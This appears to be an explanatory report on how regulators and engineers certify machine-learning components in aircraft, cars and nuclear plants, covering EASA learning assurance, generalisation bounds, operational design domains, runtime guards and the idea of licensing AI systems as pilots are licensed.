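| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| None | No limit | E |

The limits apply to the whole function. For its software, engineers must produce an amount of evidence set by the software level, rather than calculate a failure rate.

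*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) grades the possible failures of a program that recognises lamps plugged into an aircraft's computer by their electrical behaviour. Getting the colour of a cabin lamp wrong has no effect on safety. Reporting a broken emergency lamp as intact is a major failure. Mistaking another device for a lamp and powering it could start a fire, which would be catastrophic. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between these mistakes.

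The evidence for software depends on traceability. Suppose a horn must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers link this requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check it. They also trace each line of code back to a requirement, to find any that lack one. At level A, the tests must show that the height and the gear position can each independently change whether the horn sounds.

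The Overarching Properties, a framework developed with NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reduce all this to three requirements. The specified behaviour must be what people need, the software must behave as specified, and any part that nobody required must not cause unacceptable harm. Luettig and colleagues quote the second requirement as applying only "under foreseeable operating conditions".

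Conventional certification does not guarantee competence in unforeseeable conditions either. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers check how software responds to equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensors, but they can only test conditions that someone has anticipated. For conditions nobody anticipated, aircraft rely on spare systems, independent backups and the crew.

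### Why a trained model does not fit

A neural network used to find other aircraft in camera images might be required to detect a glider two kilometres away. No line of code implements that requirement, because the code only multiplies and adds numbers. The ability to recognise gliders, if the network has it, is spread over millions of learned values. Processing a single image can run almost all of the code, so a test that covers every line shows very little about whether the network meets the requirement.

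The training images also become part of the specification. If they contain no gliders seen from below, the specification has a gap that no reader of the written requirements would notice. And the network may have learned a rule that nobody wanted, such as treating any dark spot above the horizon as an aircraft. In ordinary software, engineers could find such a rule and delete it.

Luettig and colleagues conclude that current aerospace standards do not apply directly to such models. They tried two newer approaches on their lamp program. They met key objectives of the European one, but when they used the other, the Overarching Properties, to argue that the program was safe, they found several reasons to doubt the argument. A program can therefore satisfy much of a prescribed process and still have weaknesses that a more sceptical review would find.

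### The European approach, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed scheme for learned systems in aviation. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person (Level 1), AI that acts under a person's oversight (Level 2), and AI that acts with little or no real-time human intervention (Level 3).

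*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) applies what EASA calls learning assurance to a camera system that spots other aircraft. Learning assurance is a series of checks on the data, the training and the finished model that partly replaces tracing requirements to code. The work was a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, the Swiss company that built the system.

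The developer starts by defining the operational design domain (ODD). For a traffic detector, this might specify daylight, a minimum visibility, a range of altitudes, and the types and distances of aircraft to find. The ODD determines what data the developer needs. The data should be complete, covering every part of the ODD, and representative, reflecting how often each condition occurs. A collection with 100,000 images of airliners and 50 of gliders might be representative of traffic at an airport but would cover gliders poorly.

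The developer divides the data into training, validation and test sets. The developer trains the network on the training set, uses the validation set to choose between versions of it, and runs only the chosen version on the test set, since repeated attempts would weaken the evidence from a good score. Before training begins, the developer also has to decide how to measure performance and how to select a model.

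After training, the developer needs evidence that the model generalises, meaning that it performs as well on new images from the ODD as on those in the data. Cima and colleagues also call for an analysis of where the model fails, which informs the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system. There is also an independent check of whether the developer used the data correctly and whether the data matched the requirements.

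The network must then run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training. Engineers may store the network's values less precisely to save memory, which can change its answers. They therefore check its speed, memory use and accuracy again on the aircraft's computer.

The last element is monitoring in operation. Cima and colleagues write that any guarantee on unseen data requires the inputs to come from the distribution identified during development. If they don't, the evidence from the earlier steps no longer applies, and the monitor is meant to detect this. EASA also expects operators to look for declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service.

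Other software can compensate for some of the network's mistakes. If the network misses an aircraft in one image out of ten, a program that tracks objects from one image to the next can fill in the missing detection. But tracking can't help if the network fails to recognise a new type of drone, because the network will probably miss it in every image.

EASA's robustness requirements cover rare combinations of conditions and even out-of-distribution images. But a system can respond safely to such an image by rejecting it and alerting the pilot, without identifying what it shows.

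### What proved hard in practice

EASA commissioned a two-year project to find out whether developers could produce this evidence. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) applies existing methods to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and steering drones away from collisions.

The researchers identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, but none of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of them. The methods gave useful hints about tables and images but no helpful results for speech, and an expert still had to interpret the results.

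Evidence of generalisation depended on the size of the network. Learning theory supplies upper limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest is

error on new data ≤ error in training + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples, N is the number of different models that training could have produced, and δ is the chance that the limit is wrong. Take a million examples and a δ of 5%. A tiny network with 1,000 learned values of 8 bits each can take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ forms, and its error rate on new data can be at most 5.3 percentage points higher than in training. For a network with a million values of 32 bits each, the limit is 333 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

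Galibert and colleagues tested more refined limits and found the same pattern, with precise limits for moderately sized networks and inconclusive ones for deep networks. A separate test set gives a much tighter limit because it is used to evaluate only one finished model. With N equal to 1 and a million test examples, the formula gives a limit of 0.12 percentage points. But both kinds of limit assume that new data come from the same distribution as the old, so neither covers novel failures.

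Mathematical proofs of robustness had a different weakness, in that they could cover a network's whole input range only in special cases with few inputs. A proof might show, for example, that no change of up to two grey levels per pixel can make the network miss the aircraft in a particular photograph. This is far stronger than trying a thousand random changes, but it applies only to that photograph and slightly altered versions of it.

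The collision-avoidance task shows why the number of inputs matters. Its inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. A grid with ten values for each of seven inputs has 10 million points, and a computer can check them all. A grid with ten values for each pixel of a one-megapixel photograph has more points than any computer could check.

The project's researchers also questioned what a target such as 95% accuracy means for safety. An inspector may accept the remaining 5% of errors if they are scattered over trivial dents, but the program is dangerous if they include most lightning damage. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining several methods and designing the surrounding system to handle the weaknesses they reveal.

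### Where the aviation rules stand

By early December 2026, the main documents were still drafts or general plans:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA's general rules for AI | Proposed in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA's guidance on advanced automation | Draft of June 2026; comments closed in August |
| Joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due for publication on 31 December 2026 |
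| FAA's AI safety roadmap | Published in 2024 |

The proposed European rules are a response to the EU's AI Act, and EASA intends them to keep aviation as safe as it is now. They cover AI that assists people or works with them. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

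Developers can seek approval before the rules are final. EASA's 2024 concept paper lists objectives that it may apply to individual projects, although the paper says it is not yet definitive guidance. According to its AI roadmap, EASA already uses its concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, requirements written for a product that existing rules do not fully cover. The draft EASA (2026) released in June extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

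The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is meant to give manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic one way to develop learned systems. The committee began work in 2019, and in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The target has since slipped by six months, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists supporting documents for mid-2027. Luettig and colleagues report that the standard would focus at first on models trained with labelled examples and on less critical uses. Even after publication, it may therefore do little to help developers of general-purpose agents that diagnose faults in flight.

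The FAA prefers to gain experience with individual projects before it writes detailed guidance. The principles listed in its slides (FAA, 2024) include using existing regulation where possible and separating "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the agency as saying that learning systems may need active monitoring or recurrent certification. The FAA also wants to try AI first in experimental aircraft, where it accepts more risk than on scheduled passenger flights.

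The technical question is also still open in the United States. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report published in June, describes uncertainty about how to use learned systems in aircraft and certify them with confidence.

### Cars and nuclear plants

Car makers distinguish between a part that breaks and a function that was never good enough. ISO 26262 deals with breakage, such as a radar that loses power. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which includes cases where the radar works as designed but makes the car brake hard for a metal bridge.

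ISO 21448 is unusually explicit about unknown hazards. It sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones, for example through long road tests and randomised simulations. Each one they find moves to the known group. The standard does not require them to find every unknown scenario, but they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep looking after the car goes on sale.

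Bloomfield and Rushby say these searches are often massive but still incomplete. Critics they cite want developers to add formal methods, which can in principle examine every case within a stated context. This would help with a braking rule that uses speed and distance, but much less with recognising what is ahead from camera images.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI components in cars. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI component, control of the data throughout its life, and an argument that the component's remaining errors are acceptable. Much like EASA, it relies on limits set by the surrounding system and on monitoring after release to handle unforeseen conditions.

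UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, leaves more of the method to the developer. It requires a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, called a safety case, and an independent assessment of that argument. A developer might claim that a car reliably detects pedestrians at night and support this with test results and an analysis of the sensors. The standard lists many hazards the developer must address in the safety case, but sets no minimum number of test miles.

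To deal with surprises, UL 4600 has developers track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case are still true. If the car fails to detect pedestrians more often than the safety case allows for, the developer has to correct the car or the argument. This can expose a wrong assumption before anyone is hurt, if the indicator measures the right thing. An indicator for missed pedestrians would not have revealed that Cruise's software might drag a pedestrian after a collision.

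The road standards also have less legal force than aircraft certification. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal rules, and no federal agency has to approve a design before sale.

Nuclear regulation is more cautious about software in general. IEC 61513, an international standard, suggests that designers of a single software-based safety system should not claim a failure rate below about one per 10,000 demands, however carefully they built it. A plant that needs higher reliability has to add a different kind of protection, such as hard-wired circuits. Britain's regulator also expects both evidence of good engineering throughout development and separate evidence from independent checks of the finished system.

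In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint advice on AI. They recommended starting from existing safety principles and designing each system to cope with a failure of its AI component. The industry handles unforeseen conditions as it did before AI, with several layers of protection that do not depend on a correct diagnosis. A containment building, for example, holds back radioactive material whatever caused the leak.

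### What a certified boundary protects against

These frameworks certify a system for a bounded use, and the system should detect, or at least survive, any departure from that use. None requires the developer to prove that a learned component can handle every new situation. How well this approach works depends on where the novelty arises.

Restricting a system to written operating conditions works best when a new situation crosses a limit that the system can measure. Simple instruments on an aircraft can detect darkness, thick cloud or excessive altitude, and a traffic detector can then warn the pilot to stop relying on it. But if a new type of drone appears in clear daylight, every written condition is still met. Only a monitor that recognises the drone as unfamiliar could raise an alarm, and the experiment with landing images shows how unreliable such monitors can be.

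Suppose an aircraft meets an unforeseen condition once in 100,000 flight hours. Its monitor notices 90% of these conditions, its fallback copes with 99% of those noticed, and the AI component gets all the others wrong. The share handled safely is

0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1%.

The aircraft then mishandles one unforeseen condition about every 917,000 hours. To keep catastrophes below one per billion hours, fewer than one in 1,000 of the mishandled conditions could be catastrophic. With a perfect monitor, the limit would be one in 100. The limit therefore depends heavily on the monitor's detection rate, which engineers cannot measure for unforeseen conditions.

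This approach is therefore easier to defend when the AI component only assists a person. If a pilot already watches for traffic, a detector that finds most aircraft can improve safety even though it misses some. This benefit shrinks if the pilot starts to trust the detector and looks out of the window less. In an aircraft with no pilot, the same detector would have to meet a far stricter target.

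Critics also object that nobody can cover a complicated ODD with data. Six conditions with five levels each, such as five kinds of light and five kinds of cloud, already have 15,625 combinations. To find mistakes that occur only when two or three conditions coincide, testers can cover every pair or triple of levels instead of every full combination. For these six conditions, 25 well-chosen tests include every pair, and 125 include every triple.

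For a camera system, however, one test per combination is not enough. Countless images fit the description "dusk, broken cloud, small aircraft", and the network may misjudge some of them even if it judges others correctly. The tests would also miss any condition the designers left out, such as insects on the lens.

More systematic ways of writing the ODD can make such omissions less likely. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) proposes steps for deriving an AI component's ODD from the aircraft's planned operation. Applied to a collision-avoidance system, the steps produced a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same task. The added detail should help testers find gaps in the data, but it does not show that the ODD is complete or that the system is safer. The collision-avoidance system also has far fewer inputs than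 a system that processes camera images.

Developers can make the operational design domain (ODD) smaller. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest "micro-ODDs" as one way to reduce the trust placed in learned perception. An aircraft's traffic detector might have separate evidence for clear sky, haze and low sun, and the aircraft could fly more cautiously in conditions where the evidence is weak. This replaces one vague claim with several precise ones, but the aircraft then has to detect which conditions it is in.

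Uncertainty about monitors is harder to remove, because a second monitor to check the first would need checking too. Independent measurements can help. For example, many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, so a traffic detector could record every broadcasting aircraft that its camera missed. Over thousands of flights, these records would provide an estimate of the miss rate for such aircraft. The estimate would be much less informative about gliders and drones that do not broadcast.

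### Trusting the surrounding system

Bloomfield and Rushby go further, concluding from these difficulties that engineers should place as little trust as possible in the AI component. They call this the "dependability" perspective and contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which engineers try to make the AI component itself reliable through careful training, testing and internal safeguards.

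They argue that engineers cannot realistically rely mainly on preventing every fault in a learned model, since neither testing nor inspection can provide enough confidence in it. Engineers should instead assume that the model will make mistakes and surround it with simpler components that detect the mistakes or limit the damage.

Engineers already put guards around purchased software of uncertain quality, and runtime assurance follows the same principle. Bloomfield and Rushby extend it to several layers, so that a guard containing some AI has a simpler guard of its own, and conventional components protect the whole system.

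The main difficulty is perception. A simple guard can calculate whether a car will hit an obstacle, but the obstacle must first be detected, which on a public road usually requires another learned model. Using different sensors and differently trained models helps, although their failures may not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that practical systems need both perspectives, because a guard that relies on learned perception needs it to be good.

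A guard also needs a clear definition of what to prevent. This is easy for a minimum distance between aircraft and much harder for a general-purpose agent that repairs software. External limits can stop the agent from deleting protected data, but they can't detect whether a permitted settings change will cause an overload next week. For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure, but they add that resilience is not enough where a failure would be irreversible.

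Extra layers can cause accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many failures of complex systems come from unexpected interactions between parts that all work as specified, and they count the 737 MAX accidents among these failures. A guard may also block the right response to a novel failure. A rule that forbids an airliner to descend towards anything except a runway would prevent many crashes, but it would also have ruled out the landing on the Hudson River.

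This last objection matters most for novel failures. A guard makes a system predictable by restricting it to actions its designers understood, but a novel failure may require an action they didn't consider. The case for guards is still strong where stopping or landing early is usually safe. It is weaker for a spacecraft that is already landing, whose only safe action may be an unusual one.

### Licensing AI as people are licensed

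Authorities license pilots after a medical check, written examinations, flight tests and supervised practice, then test them again throughout their careers. They do this without tracing a pilot's neurons to written requirements. The engineer and former US Navy pilot Missy Cummings proposed in 2019 that regulators adapt such examinations to autonomous systems.

Supporters can argue that licensing judges candidates by their performance, which is what matters. An examiner can present unfamiliar emergencies without knowing how the candidate reasons. A developer can also test one version of an AI system on thousands of simulated emergencies in a day, more than a human pilot could ever take. The result applies to every identical copy, whereas one pilot's pass is little evidence of another's skill.

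A short examination works for people partly because examiners already know a lot about people. A learner who drives well for 40 minutes will almost certainly recognise a child in a fancy-dress costume, even if none appeared during the test. Examiners have no comparable basis for inferring how an AI system will handle situations its test left out. On the simple questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, success on three versions of a puzzle did not reliably predict success on a fourth.

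The FAA takes the opposite approach in its principles. It tells staff not to personify AI, which it describes as an engineering tool and not an intelligent being. A licence also makes a person responsible for using it properly. An AI system cannot take on that responsibility, so a manufacturer or operator would have to hold the licence.

Supervised practice is easier to adopt than the full analogy, and some regulators already require a version of it. California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a human driver on board, testing them without one, and offering a public service. It can also withdraw a whole fleet's permit, as it did after the Cruise accident.

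Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical counterpart, which they call bootstrapping. A new system initially needs only enough evidence to cover its first year, when few copies are in service. If the fleet will operate for 100,000 hours that year and engineers have strong prior confidence that the system contains no faults, about 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support the claim that the fleet will get through the year safely. That year's experience then supports a claim about the next, larger fleet.

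The method depends on the prior confidence, which conventional engineering provides but a trained model alone does not. Koopman accepts bootstrapping on that condition but objects when developers rely only on tests and accumulated experience. He also warns that early users face a higher risk. For an AI system, the confidence would have to come mostly from the guards around it or from a long record with very similar models. Each retrained version would need some examination of its own, because retraining can remove abilities as well as add them.

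Practice under supervision also provides few novel failures. US airline pilots normally need 1,500 hours of flying for a full licence, and many reach that total without a serious emergency, so airlines use simulators to rehearse emergencies. An AI repair agent could start by proposing repairs for engineers to approve, then be allowed to carry out the kinds it had repeatedly got right. Permission to repair unfamiliar failures would have to depend on how well it handled simulated ones, or on how reliably it stopped and called an engineer when a failure matched nothing it had been approved to repair.
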